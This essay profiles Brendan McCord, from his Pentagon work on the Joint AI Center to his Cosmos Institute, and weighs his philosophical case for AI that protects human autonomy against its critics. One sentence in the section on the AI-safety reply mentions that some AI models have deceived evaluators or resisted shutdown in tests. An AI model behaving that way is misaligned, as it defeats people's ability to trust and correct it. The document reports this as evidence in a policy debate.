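# Brendan McCord and the Cosmos Institute: human autonomy as the aim of AI

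## Who is Brendan McCord, and what led him from military AI to philosophy?

Brendan McCord is an American technology entrepreneur and former Defense Department official who founded the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that trains and funds people to build artificial intelligence with philosophical questions in mind. He argues that AI systems should be judged by whether they strengthen or weaken people's capacity to direct their own lives. His most frequent warning is that people may hand one small decision after another to a machine until they no longer decide much for themselves, a condition he calls "autocomplete for life." He had already worked on submarines, in military AI and in insurance technology when, by his own account, he discovered philosophy around 2021.

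### Submarines, startups and Silicon Valley

McCord studied engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and served in the US Navy as a submarine officer, spending more than 600 days underwater. He earned an MBA at Harvard Business School, invested in young technology companies at the venture firm Lux Capital, and led a team of machine-learning researchers at a startup whose backers included Bill Gates and In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves the US intelligence agencies. These details come from *Brendan McCord*, a profile that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote while he was working for the Pentagon.

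McCord joined the government after hearing a speech by Ash Carter, then secretary of defense. In an interview with the podcast Eye on AI in about August 2019, he recalled Carter saying that the department had reached an inflection point with AI. McCord took this as "a clarion call" and became head of machine learning at the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx). DIUx was the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office for bringing commercial technology into the military. There he built large datasets and tried to set speed records for training neural networks. He also helped apply a program for solving games with hidden information to a military planning problem.

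### The Joint AI Center and the first AI strategy

In 2018 Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, counted 592 AI projects in the department, according to *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (Military Times, 2018). No single organization housed them. A year later, McCord complained that each project managed its data, development and purchasing in its own way, which made the whole effort slow and costly. The proposed solution predated McCord's involvement. GovAI's *JAIC* traces it to October 2016, when the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders who advise the department's leaders, called for a central organization for applied AI research.

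On June 27, 2018, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of that organization, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). In *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update* (2018), Inside Government Contracts reported that the center would run "National Mission Initiatives," large projects that applied AI to urgent problems the armed services shared. It would also build up data, tools and expertise for the whole department, work with industry, and help write standards for developing AI. Any AI effort costing more than $15 million a year had to coordinate with it. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Sets Big Goals for Its New AI Center* (2018), a service might bring the center a problem, such as classifying objects in surveillance data, and the center's researchers would build a solution with outside groups. The Pentagon expected the center to have about 200 employees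 within two years.

The center began much smaller, with around 40 people on loan from other parts of the department. Its first initiative addressed floods and wildfires. During Hurricane Florence, in September 2018, a team from the center worked with other agencies on a prototype for recovering people and inspecting infrastructure, according to FedScoop's *Leadership offers a few clues*. McCord called the effort "a very humble first start" and declined to describe the prototype.

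The center was the main instrument of a wider plan. The Department of Defense sent its first AI strategy to Congress in June 2018 and published an unclassified summary in February 2019. The department's case for haste rested on China and Russia, whose investments in military AI threatened to "erode our technological and operational advantages." Its answer was to speed up the use of AI in nearly everything the military does, from interpreting imagery to predicting when an aircraft part will fail. The plan had five strands:

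- putting AI to work on key missions;
- building a common foundation of data and tools;
- training a workforce;
- working with companies, universities and allies;
- leading in military ethics and AI safety.

The second strand is somewhat relevant to McCord's later thought. The department expected the most transformative uses of AI to come from people in the field, "in contexts far removed from centralized offices and laboratories." The center would supply shared tools, and people in the field would run the experiments. In 2019, McCord described this arrangement of decentralized projects built on a common base as one of the strategy's aims.

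The department restated its existing policy on autonomous weapons, a 2012 directive under which commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also promised a set of ethical principles and research into AI that is less prone to accidents and easier to explain.

McCord's later biographies credit him with a large role in this. The Mercatus Center's profile, *Brendan McCord*, calls him "principal founder" of the department's first applied AI organization and "author" of its first AI strategy. HAI Lab (2026), in a biography for an Oxford lecture, says he "built" the organization.

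Records from the time suggest that McCord had a large role but shared it with others. He presented the new center to the Defense Innovation Board two weeks after Shanahan's order, and that October FedScoop introduced him as its "chief architect." But an editor's note in *A Primer on Artificial Intelligence for Military Leaders* (Trent and Lathrop, 2018), published that August, credits Army colonel Stoney Trent with leading the effort to set up the center. Virginia Tech's *Stoney Trent* also credits him with designing it and securing more than $350 million for it. The Modern War Institute's *Teaching Technology, Innovation, and Modern War at Stanford, Part 4* names a third candidate, the center's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (not the deputy secretary). That claim is the weakest of the three, since he told a Senate subcommittee in March 2019 that he had held the post for a little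 over two months, and the center was by then nearly nine months old.

McCord's role in the strategy is harder to establish, because the published summary names no individual author. The host of Eye on AI introduced him as the man who wrote it, but McCord said "we created a strategy," and an earlier Brookings biography describes him as "an author." The Brookings description fits the evidence best. McCord was one of the center's main designers and played a leading role in the strategy, but the public record does not support giving him sole credit for either.

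### Project Maven and the ethics of military AI

The deputy secretary also meant to move Project Maven into the new center. Maven was a Pentagon effort to apply machine learning to video, largely from drones. Google worked on it under a contract worth $9 million, according to Ignatius in *Pentagon seeks to gain trust of computer engineers*. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter objecting to building "warfare technology," and the company declined to renew the contract.

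Little is publicly known about McCord's involvement in Maven. According to his CNAS profile, he supported the Maven team, and in 2019 he said that he "helped manage the Google effort." Neither source describes what he decided or built, or what he thought of the protest at the time. He later acknowledged that with Maven "we probably took steps forward and took steps backward." He thought the government should win companies over with its purchasing power and inspiring missions rather than compel them.

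The protest did shape what McCord said in public. At the board's July 2018 meeting, he announced that the department's work would include "ethics, humanitarian considerations, long-term and short-term AI safety," and that the department was asking the board to help draft principles for military AI, as C4ISRNET reported in *For DIUx, the future of AI is more than JAIC* (2018). He tied AI to the military's basic task, "to keep peace, deter war," and to protecting the values "that came out of the Enlightenment." The board delivered its recommendations in 2019, and the Pentagon adopted principles based on them in early 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles*.

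Giving his personal views in the 2019 interview, McCord said he was deeply troubled by China's use of AI to watch its own population and its export of the same tools. But he thought the United States fell short most outside defense, in economic competitiveness and in what he called the future of democracy. He wanted the government to use its buying power to create a market for ethical and safe systems, such as accountable facial recognition. He also suggested a free Western standard useful enough to crowd out systems without off switches. He took no position on autonomous weapons in the interview.

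He also put the price of his program at around $100 billion of federal money over five years. When the interviewer asked whether a central authority should coordinate the spending, McCord agreed that for coherence it "would be best managed in one structure," with other agencies carrying out the work. The answer is striking because he would soon make decentralization one of his three principles. The two positions can be reconciled, since he was talking about public budgets and wanted the projects to stay decentralized, but he was plainly more comfortable with central direction then than he is now.

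### From insurance to Aristotle

McCord left the Pentagon in early 2019 for Tulco, a holding company that the investor Thomas Tull had set up to bring AI into slow-moving industries. He became president of its AI arm, Tulco Labs, and head of Altway Insurance, an AI-backed brokerage that Tulco launched with the insurance broker Acrisure, as reported in Intelligent Insurer's *Acrisure launches new AI-backed brokerage with investment firm Tulco*. In July 2020 Acrisure (2020) announced that it had bought Tulco's insurance practice and that McCord would become president of its new technology group.

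The Acrisure deal is almost certainly the source of the claim in most of his biographies that he founded two AI startups that sold for a combined $400 million. Bloomberg valued the deal at that amount, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Broker Acrisure Acquires Tulco's Artificial Intelligence Insurance Business* (2020). The biographies don't name the two companies, but they are most likely Tulco Labs and Altway. If so, the $400 million was the value of a single transaction, which Acrisure paid for in its own shares.

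After the sale, McCord was free to consider what to do next. In a 2026 reader Q&A on the Cosmos Institute's blog, he recalled sitting down one night, after putting his children to bed, and wondering whether he could write what he believed on a single sheet of paper. He could not, and he began to read seriously, starting with the ancient Greeks. In *From Philosophy to Code* (2025), a conversation with Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, he said that a philosophy elective at MIT had not interested him. This time he had a question of his own, what it means to live well, and he got far more from the texts when he read them in a group.

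McCord barely mentions military AI when he explains how he came to philosophy. He told Green that his path ran through his upbringing, his time on the submarine, the birth of his second child and the sale of his companies. Asked in 2026 which experiences had formed him, he named his childhood home, the submarine and fatherhood. He doesn't say in either account what he learned about autonomy from his Pentagon work, or whether he would now judge that work differently.

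McCord still draws on the Enlightenment values he invoked before the Defense Innovation Board. In 2026 he called the translation of philosophy into law the "proudest achievement of the eighteenth century" and set out to translate philosophy into computer code. His view of machine advice has changed more. In 2018 he told the board that AI would let people "see more deeply" and be "offered better advice" (Ferdinando, 2018, *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board*). By 2025 he worried about teenagers who take that advice on everything and stop deliberating.

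### The founding of the Cosmos Institute

McCord helped turn his private reading into a program for others at the Mercatus Center, a George Mason University research center devoted to classical liberalism, the political tradition that values individual liberty, free markets and limited government. As the center's first Entrepreneur in Residence, he helped develop the John Stuart Mill Fellowship, a one-year course of study for business and social leaders, and he joined its first class of eleven in 2023. The fellows met for three colloquia on thinkers such as Mill, Adam Smith, Alexis de Tocqueville and F. A. Hayek. McCord told the center that he wanted to turn successful founders into "philosopher-entrepreneurs."

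The Cosmos Institute, which he launched in 2024, grew out of the same circle. Tyler Cowen, the Mercatus Center's faculty director, became a founding fellow, and two of McCord's classmates from the Mill Fellowship, Zoe Weinberg and Jason Zhao, helped found its grants program. The term "philosopher-entrepreneur" gave way to "philosopher-builder," meaning a technologist who reasons about human ends and builds accordingly. The institute's founding announcement presented it as an alternative to two camps McCord had described in an essay earlier that year, one that wants to pause AI for fear of catastrophe and one that embraces technological progress almost without reservation. The institute opened with fellowships, grants, seminars and a new laboratory at Oxford.

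The institute bases its work on three principles, which it calls its pillars. Truth-seeking, which the announcement called "reason," is the idea, drawn from Mill, that AI should expose people to a wider range of opinions and push them to inquire instead of settling for easy answers. Decentralization is the idea, taken from Tocqueville's account of American democracy, that free people forming their own associations sustain a healthy society better than control from the top. Human autonomy, which McCord traces to Aristotle, combines freedom from outside control with the ability to think and decide for oneself.

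The debate McCord was entering used several specialized terms. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals and values people intend. An existential risk is a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little human supervision.

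## Why does McCord put human autonomy at the center of AI?

McCord's case for autonomy starts from the claim that people have to pursue a good life for themselves, get hurt and learn from it. In a discussion with Green about love, family, creative work and the pursuit of wisdom, he said these "can't be given to you on a platter." An AI system that supplied the right answer to every personal question would therefore take away part of what made the answers worth having.

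In his speech *Tool or Tyrant*, given at the site of Aristotle's school in Athens, McCord distinguished inner freedom, which a person develops over time, from protection against coercion. His writing about chatbots mostly concerns inner freedom, since nobody forces people to ask a chatbot what to do.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A flourishing life requires self-direction.
2. Self-direction is a capacity that people develop and keep by using it.
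3. AI makes it unusually easy to hand over judgment, and the better the advice, the stronger the temptation.
4. Each small handover looks harmless, but many of them together weaken the capacity, even if every piece of advice was good.

In the Cosmos Institute's *AI vs. the Self-Directed Career*, McCord describes an end point, "autocomplete for life," in which software moves from suggesting the next word to suggesting the next action, the next career move and finally the next purpose. He says this is possible but not inevitable.

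There are two complaints here. If choosing is part of living well, a person who hands over choices loses something immediately, even if his abilities don't change. If his ability to choose also decays, he may later be unable to take those choices back. Philosophy can support the first complaint, but the second needs evidence about what people can still do after years of relying on AI.

### The older authors behind the argument

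The first two steps come from Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, flourishing (*eudaimonia*) is the activity of living well by exercising one's highest capacities. Aristotle also argues that people become just by doing just things, as builders learn to build by building. McCord follows him on both points but openly disagrees with his view that the law should train citizens in virtue. McCord thinks this view needs "a liberal corrective," because free markets and individual liberty have produced so much of what people need to flourish.

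He says less about a second difference. McCord most fears the loss of deliberation about ends, but Aristotle writes in Book III that we deliberate about what leads to our ends and not about the ends themselves. Many scholars read this loosely, since working out what a good life consists of is also a way of pursuing one. Aristotle also says that we bring in advisers on important matters because we don't trust ourselves to decide alone. An Aristotelian therefore can't object to advice on big questions as such, so McCord's objection has to be about how people use it.

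McCord takes from Humboldt, the Prussian philosopher and statesman, the idea that people become themselves through work and choices of their own. He presents Humboldt as issuing a warning as mechanization began to reshape society, but the book he cites, *The Limits of State Action*, is about government. Humboldt wrote it in the early 1790s to argue that a state which looks after its citizens' welfare makes them passive, and that whatever people do only under guidance remains foreign to them. McCord's extension of this argument from officials to algorithms is reasonable, because Humboldt's point about guidance doesn't depend on who provides it. However, people can stop using an AI tool more easily than they can escape the state. In *You Are Not a Function*, McCord discusses Humboldt's later plan for a new university in Berlin. Humboldt had earlier argued that the state should stay out of education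 altogether, so he evidently came to think that some public institutions could help people direct themselves.

McCord's argument is closest to that of Mill, who took the epigraph of *On Liberty* (1859) from Humboldt. The institute credits Mill with its truth-seeking pillar and Aristotle with autonomy, yet nearly all of the autonomy argument is in Mill's third chapter. Mill writes that "the mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used," and McCord often compares judgment to a muscle. Mill grants that someone might be guided onto a good path without exercising any judgment, but asks what his "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He then imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even ordinary people for them.

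Mill also thought that protecting individuality would benefit society. Foster (2026) summarizes his hope that "experiments in living," which at first offend a community, will show the next generation how to innovate. Foster adds that Mill never worked out how the experimenters' example spreads to everyone else. McCord gives a related warning that a society becomes fragile, "and boring," when too many people follow a single decision rule.

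The fourth step comes from Tocqueville. Near the end of *Democracy in America*, he imagines a mild and watchful power that provides for citizens' needs and keeps them in permanent childhood. McCord calls this "soft despotism," a label that later readers gave the passage. Tocqueville himself said that the old words, despotism and tyranny, did not fit. In the same chapter he argues that freedom matters more in small things than in great ones, because people face control over small things every day and gradually learn to give up their own will. This is very close to McCord's worry about "micro-abdications of judgment."

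Tocqueville's remedy was practice in local government. Rodríguez quotes his line that township institutions are to freedom "what primary schools are to science," because they let people taste freedom and get used to it. McCord repeats this lesson and adds juries, churches and associations. But Tocqueville had collective practice in mind. The Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine* explains that he feared citizens who withdrew into a small circle of family and friends. A man who planned every day by himself, without any software, could still be one of them. Ballingall, a political scientist, argues that Tocqueville also thought free people needed moral authority, and that the freedom to choose one's way of life destroys itself unless people look beyond themselves for counsel. McCord draws far more on Tocqueville's criticism of dependence than on his defense of authority.

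### A friend who lets ChatGPT plan his day

*Transcript for Interview with Brendan McCord on Autonomy and AI* (Bi, 2025) includes a test case for the argument. Johnathan Bi, who runs Cosmos programs with McCord, has a friend who uses ChatGPT for hours every day as "an operating system for his life." The friend asks it where to eat and what to text women on dating apps, and Bi says he has it write his schedule every morning. Bi considers him one of the smartest people he knows. The advice is good, and ChatGPT already picks better restaurants than the friend does.

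This is a fair test because the advice is good. In a speech published by the Institute for Ethics in AI (2026), Philipp Koralus, who directs the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) at Oxford, defines agency as "being able to take effective means to your ends." Bi's friend has probably gained agency, since he eats better and may get more dates. McCord's question is whether he has also lost autonomy.

Letting the system choose restaurants seems to matter least. Letting it set the schedule matters more, because filling a day requires ranking what belongs in it, and putting the gym ahead of a visit to a lonely friend is a small moral judgment. The texts raise another difficulty because the woman who receives them is getting to know someone who did not write them. McCord holds that relationships and obligations lose their character when a person's actions toward others aren't his own, and that seems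 right in this case.

Over time, the friend gets less practice in deciding what he wants and makes fewer of the mistakes from which McCord thinks people learn. The software also shapes the tastes it serves. If he says after a year that he loves his life, he may be right, or he may have come to want whatever the software tends to suggest.

However, Bi does not report that his friend has become worse at anything. The friend may read the schedule critically each morning and change half of it, and may spend the time he saves on decisions he cares about more. The case shows how someone could come to depend on AI, but not that this man has been harmed.

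McCord's best-known example is even weaker evidence. *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* (McCord, 2025), published on the Cosmos Institute's blog, begins with the "Claude Boys," supposedly high school students who carry Anthropic's chatbot everywhere and ask it what to do. A reader commented that he had made the meme by editing a real Reddit post about "coin boys." McCord corrected the essay's account of where the post came from. He describes the post as a joke and bases his argument on the hundreds of people online who then adopted the role. It is unknown how many of them actually let Claude run their lives.

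### The case for deferring to AI

In the essay, McCord lists four arguments against his own view that a defender of deference to AI might make. People neglect scale, caring more about one identifiable victim than about thousands of statistical ones. They are morally confused, because their intuitions evolved for life in small groups. They fail to coordinate on problems such as pandemics and climate change. They also fail to satisfy their own preferences, for example when they drink too much. If an AI system could do better on all four counts, refusing its guidance might look negligent.

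McCord told Green that "very serious philosophers" would endorse such outsourcing, especially effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The essay doesn't establish this. The one contemporary philosopher it quotes is Will MacAskill, who says we have "almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like." MacAskill is expressing uncertainty there, and he doesn't recommend obeying a machine.

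McCord's main reply to those who defend deferring to AI is that they treat life as a set of outcomes. He argues that people who are given the right results miss the effort through which they would have matured. He adds that some goods can't be put on a common scale, and that a person's particular loyalties aren't errors for an impartial system to correct. He anticipates the objection that moral philosophers have always asked people to look beyond their own point of view. Adam Smith, for example, asked people to imagine an impartial spectator, but they still do the judging themselves, whereas a person who defers to AI receives a judgment already formed.

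McCord also argues that it is contradictory to say we have almost no idea what the best futures look like and still be confident that maximizing expected value is the right rule to give the machine. This objection applies to anyone who wants to lock in a rule now, but it has little force against someone who wants AI to help people find out what they should value.

The replies are least convincing on coordination. They describe what a person loses by deferring, but in a pandemic much of the harm from one person's bad judgment falls on others. McCord accepts that freedom will lead to some harm. He told Green that people will make "heartbreakingly bad and tragic decisions" and that society can cushion some of the damage. But the essay has little about people harmed by someone else's choices, and his answer to them depends on his case for decentralization, which draws on Hayek.

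### Which delegations are harmless?

McCord isn't against handing tasks to machines. In *How can we develop AI that helps, rather than harms, people?*, he repeats the old promise that technology will increase the number of important things we can do "without thinking." In *AI: Standing at the Crossroads*, he grants that habits, tools and mental offloading help civilization advance, but warns that they can also create dangerous dependence.

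McCord judges whether a use of AI threatens autonomy by what a person hands over to it and how the person treats its output. In Big Think's *Will AI erode human autonomy, or help us preserve it?*, he puts sorting an inbox and queuing the next song "in the realm of convenience," but sees danger in letting AI settle a person's next job, relationship or purpose. He told Green that he doesn't much mind being a bad navigator, but that losing the ability to deliberate about his ends would threaten his chance to flourish. He also distinguishes using AI as a tool, with its output as material for one's own judgment, from deferring to it and letting it decide.

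Both distinctions are useful, but neither gives a person a reliable test. It is rarely obvious which decisions involve ends, as the friend's schedule shows. On this argument, the harm also comes from many delegations that each look harmless, so a person who judges them one at a time will keep approving them. McCord wavers about trivial cases. In *Tool or Tyrant* he complains that even the automatic toilet flusher "removes the tiniest act of virtue."

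Everyone defers to others, which poses a problem for the distinction by manner. A reader of the Cosmos Institute's blog pointed out that modern life requires trust in doctors, engineers and other specialists whose work outsiders can't check, and wondered whether people could learn autonomy in more than a few niches. McCord could reply that a patient who trusts a surgeon about the operation can still decide whether to have it. That is a good answer for surgery, but it helps less when the advice concerns the decision itself, as a chatbot's often does.

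McCord proposes "reflective discernment," the ability to tell one's reasoned judgments from the pull of an algorithm's suggestion. A person who had lost this ability would have trouble noticing the loss, but McCord's examples suggest a practical test. He describes a designer who sometimes sketches by hand and a physician who sometimes works through a diagnosis without AI prompts. People could likewise switch the system off now and then to see whether they can still do the task and explain their choices. The test would work well for diagnosis but less well for choosing a purpose in life, where there is no known correct answer to check against.

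### What studies of reliance have measured

McCord supports the claim that reliance weakens judgment mostly with examples and history. His favorite statistic, that AI "mediates 20%" of waking life, isn't evidence for it. By his own description, the figure covers time with smartphones, automated systems and digital interfaces, and much of that contact with software doesn't involve handing over judgment. He also notes that about 80 percent of free workers in early America were self-employed, against about 10 percent of Americans today. That is a great change in how people work, but it doesn't show that employees are worse at running their own lives.

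*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practiced mathematics without AI, with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, or with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and held back the answers. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 percent and the tutoring version by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI. Students who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as those who had practiced without AI.

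Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) discuss an experiment of this design and conclude that offloading practice to AI "will almost certainly compromise skill acquisition." They distinguish skills, which people acquire through practice, from basic abilities such as working memory and attention. The distinction matters for McCord because, if judgment is a skill, as Aristotle thought, the result should worry parents whose children ask a chatbot what to do. But the students failed to learn something new, which doesn't show that adults lose judgment they already have. The tutoring version also suggests that much depends on how the software is built.

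In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed and interviewed 666 people of different ages and levels of education and found a strong negative correlation, about −0.68, between use of AI tools and critical thinking. Mental offloading appeared to explain part of the link. The correlation can't show which came first, and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more often.

Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT reported in 2025 that people who had written essays with ChatGPT struggled to quote from them afterward. This result needs similar care because the study had 54 participants, and Sarkar (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, warns readers to interpret the study's memory results cautiously.

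None of these studies measured deliberation about how to live, which is what McCord cares about most. A proper test would assign some people to use AI for personal decisions and others to do without it, follow both groups for years, and then see how well they choose on their own. Until someone runs one, the claim that good advice gradually destroys judgment is a plausible extrapolation from findings about mathematics homework.

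### Aligned to whose values?

Even an AI system that reliably does what people want leaves open whose wants it should follow and what people should want. McCord answers that AI should protect each person's ability to work this out. Critics have attacked this answer from two sides.

The philosopher R. J. Snell argued in "Ethics Won't Save Us From AI" (*The New Atlantis*, fall 2024) that McCord says too little about the good. Snell was criticizing the essay in which McCord proposed a third way between fear of AI and enthusiasm for it, and wrote that reason must "act as an umpire among the various competing views." Snell replies that an umpire has to know the purpose of the game. He argues that people can use logic to find the best means to a goal they have already chosen, but they need practical wisdom to choose the goal. In his view, practical wisdom requires a substantial account of human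 nature and works only within a tradition. He recommends the Aristotelian tradition and admits that many people will reject it.

The criticism fits that essay better than it fits McCord's work as a whole. In *Tool or Tyrant* he says that activities that exercise people's "social, rational, poetic, and bodily energies" are good in themselves. But he says this view doesn't depend on "natural" teleology, the idea that human nature has a built-in purpose, because ordinary experience is enough to show which activities are worthwhile. Snell thinks an ethics without such a purpose has nothing to aim at, so the two still disagree about the basis for calling these activities good.

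In the Cosmos Institute's 2026 question-and-answer session, *Can Old Ideas Survive the AI Age?*, a reader named Turner Halle made the opposite objection. Halle wrote that not everyone shares the values of truth-seeking, decentralization and autonomy, and that China's AI strategy is just as coherent from different premises. Halle asked what makes the Cosmos values more than "a well-packaged preference".

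McCord conceded that the pillars are substantive commitments, but claimed that autonomy has a special status. He argued that a moral framework has legitimate force over a person only if that person can genuinely endorse it, which requires autonomy. Even utilitarianism, which in McCord's view dissolves individual judgment into total welfare, depends on people judging for themselves that it is true. He concluded that autonomy is more than one preference among others because it makes moral commitment possible.

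He then raised two hard cases himself. The first is the Ash'ari tradition of Islamic theology, in which God's command makes things right whether or not human reason endorses it. McCord answered that a person who freely submits still does something very different from one who never had a choice. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because an Ash'ari theologian can accept the difference and still hold that the command binds both people. The second case is a secular collectivist who says that social harmony comes first because nobody lives well amid disorder. McCord thought this "partly right," but replied that harmony is merely imposed unless people can help judge its terms. This reply is stronger, though a collectivist could allow people that say and still rank harmony above autonomy when the two conflict.

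The endorsement argument therefore partly answers Halle. It explains why someone who cares about sincere moral commitment should also care about autonomy. It doesn't show how much autonomy a person needs, or that autonomy should take priority when it conflicts with other goods. McCord recognizes some of these limits. He denies offering a "final doctrine" for every civilization, and calls his judgment that China's approach will prove brittle "a bet, not a proof."

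This standard also does little to satisfy Snell. Suppose the friend with the ChatGPT schedule has thought carefully about his life and concluded that the software plans it better than he does. He endorses the arrangement, so by this standard he is autonomous and McCord has no grounds to object. To say that the friend is still missing something, McCord needs the stronger claim that making one's own choices is part of a good life. Snell wants a substantial claim of this kind, but Halle can call it contestable.

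McCord has one way to narrow the gap. In the same session he said that people must remain able to "question, revise, and refuse the system's guidance when it matters most." By that standard, the friend must still be able to change his mind. If years of good advice would leave him unable to, even someone who cares only about endorsement has a reason to object. This reply requires less agreement about the good life, but it depends on the claim about lost capacity, which researchers have yet to test.

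## Why does he reject existential-risk pessimism, accelerationism and central control?

McCord criticizes both pessimists and accelerationists in *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, a Cosmos Institute essay he wrote in 2024, before the institute opened. He thinks both sides lose sight of the individual, the pessimists by trusting a central authority to keep everyone safe and the accelerationists by valuing progress more than the people it is supposed to benefit. In his "third way", he shares the accelerationists' hope for technology but asks what the technology is for.

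### Three schools of pessimism

McCord calls three overlapping movements "existential pessimism": rationalism, longtermism and effective altruism. He considers them the dominant force in AI philosophy. He put their economic activity over ten years at $883 million and later raised that to about $1.5 billion.

The rationalists are an online movement that grew around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. McCord accuses them of reducing reason to a procedure in which people update probabilities as evidence comes in, assign a value to each possible outcome and choose accordingly. He wants reason to judge between goals as well.

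Longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future, so extinction worries them more than almost anything else. McCord complains that this worry makes them overlook "banal" harms such as isolation, propaganda and the loss of white-collar jobs. He also fears their remedies. He writes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom "predicts and indeed recommends" a transnational sovereign made possible by AI, under which people would live comfortably and stop using their freedom. That overstates Bostrom's position. In 2019, Bostrom argued that global governance and intensive policing could protect a world in which one invention might destroy civilization, but he also discussed the dangers of both.

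McCord objects to effective altruism by asking why the amount of suffering should matter if distance from the sufferer doesn't. Effective altruists can easily answer that if everyone's suffering counts equally, two people's suffering counts for more than one person's. He is more persuasive when he argues, as he later did against deferring to AI, that goods such as family love and religious devotion can't be measured on a common scale.

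### Does the case for caution need an infinite loss?

McCord's most specific charge is that effective altruists multiply a tiny probability of doom by an infinite loss. He is right to reject that argument, because if the loss were infinite, any probability above zero would make the expected loss infinite too. A one-in-a-trillion risk would be as urgent as an even chance, and any step that reduced it would be justified whatever its ordinary drawbacks.

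However, the case for caution doesn't depend on infinite stakes. A 5 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, more than six times the number of people who die each year from all causes. Even a 1 percent chance amounts to 80 million, counting only people alive today.

This arithmetic doesn't show that the risk is 5 percent, or that any given policy is worth having. A policy's benefit depends on how much it lowers the risk. Cutting the risk from 5 to 4 percent would save 80 million lives in expectation, which one would then weigh against delayed medicines and lost freedoms. McCord could dispute the estimate or the remedy, but he can't dismiss the argument by saying it relies on infinity.

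His charge does come close to describing some longtermist writing. Bostrom has argued that the future could hold so many people that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs enormous benefits today. His argument uses finite numbers but has much the same problem. People who fear that AI may kill them within decades don't need this argument.

### The reply from AI safety

When McCord posted the Cosmos Institute's founding announcement on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, a user called RobertM answered the earlier essay point by point. RobertM said that nobody they had met working on AI risk put the chance of extinction below 1 percent, and that most estimates ran from 5 to about 99.5 percent. RobertM said these estimates rest on specific arguments about how capable future systems will be and what motives current training methods will give them, and wanted McCord to address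 those arguments instead of offering "a transparently silly reframing of Pascal's Wager." A second commenter agreed and asked McCord to explain where particular safety researchers go wrong.

The estimates are weak evidence that the risk is high. They are one person's impression of a self-selected group, since people who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of working on it. But RobertM is a good source on how people in the field reason, and McCord misdescribed their reasoning.

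The label "pessimism" is also misleading, because many people who fear AI expect wonderful things from it if it doesn't kill them. RobertM noticed that McCord credits the optimists with gratitude for science and capitalism shortly after describing the rationalists' hope that technology will overcome suffering and death. RobertM also denied that effective altruists put moral ends beyond debate, calling such debate "EA's whole deal, at least as a philosophy."

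McCord cites humility as one reason not to concentrate on catastrophe, since he thinks human reason is bad at foreseeing technology's long-term effects. RobertM replied that McCord makes forecasts too, since he expects his own path to turn out better than the others. Uncertainty is also no reason to assume that the risk is small. Some AI models have deceived their evaluators or resisted shutdown in tests. This strengthens the case that developers can lose control of their systems, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

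McCord accepts that catastrophe is a real concern. In the 2024 essay he sympathized with the fear and encouraged work on "species-level catastrophes." In the Cosmos Institute's 2026 question-and-answer session he went further and said he doesn't take the safety of superintelligent AI for granted. He would trust highly capable systems only as far as they remain "corrigible, contestable," meaning that people can still correct and challenge them, as many safety researchers also want.

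He disagrees with them much more about remedies. In the founding announcement he called a pause in AI development "impossible in an open society" and unwise, and asked readers to imagine a pause before Darwin or Einstein. But scientists in open societies have paused research before, as in 1974, when molecular biologists agreed to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA while they worked out safety rules. Einstein is also an awkward example, because democracies have kept nuclear weapons research secret and under state control since the 1940s. A pause in AI might still fail, especially if rival countries ignored it, but McCord would need to argue that separately.

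### What accelerationists leave out

McCord has more in common with the accelerationists. He shares their gratitude for science and markets and their belief that people can shape the future. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote a techno-optimist manifesto, even borrows Hayek's idea of the market as a "discovery machine." But McCord objects that many accelerationists expect technology and capital to steer themselves, whereas earlier liberals such as Locke and Montesquieu relied on individual rights and limited government to guide progress.

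McCord finds two views of AI among accelerationists. Some regard humanity as one stage in a physical process and would accept AI as its successor. Others, including Andreessen at times, regard AI as a tool. The charge that accelerationists make progress an end in itself fits the first group but fits the second badly, because someone who wants faster AI in order to cure diseases already has a human purpose. McCord seems to recognize this, since he limited the charge to "some proponents" in the founding announcement.

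McCord's better argument, against those who see AI as a tool, is that a tool doesn't supply its own purpose, so people still have to decide together what is worth doing with it. He thinks Andreessen's militant style, in which every doubt counts as an attack, discourages that discussion.

In a later podcast with the investor Joe Lonsdale, McCord described four camps: doomsayers, accelerationists, regulators and techno-authoritarians. The added camps make the list more useful, because someone can favor regulation without expecting doom, and a government may seek control for reasons unrelated to safety. His 2024 essay had also left out a large group of critics, the scholars who study AI's present harms and trace them to systemic inequality. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) places them alongside the existential-risk and accelerationist camps.

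### Taxis and cosmos

McCord's summary of pessimism in *AI: Standing at the Crossroads* shows that the pessimists' support for central control troubles him most. He says they propose everything from pauses to bombing data centers, and "above all" centralized, transnational governance. Many people in AI safety want narrower measures, such as testing before release. McCord would object to central control even if he accepted the pessimists' view of the danger, because his objection rests on a theory of knowledge.

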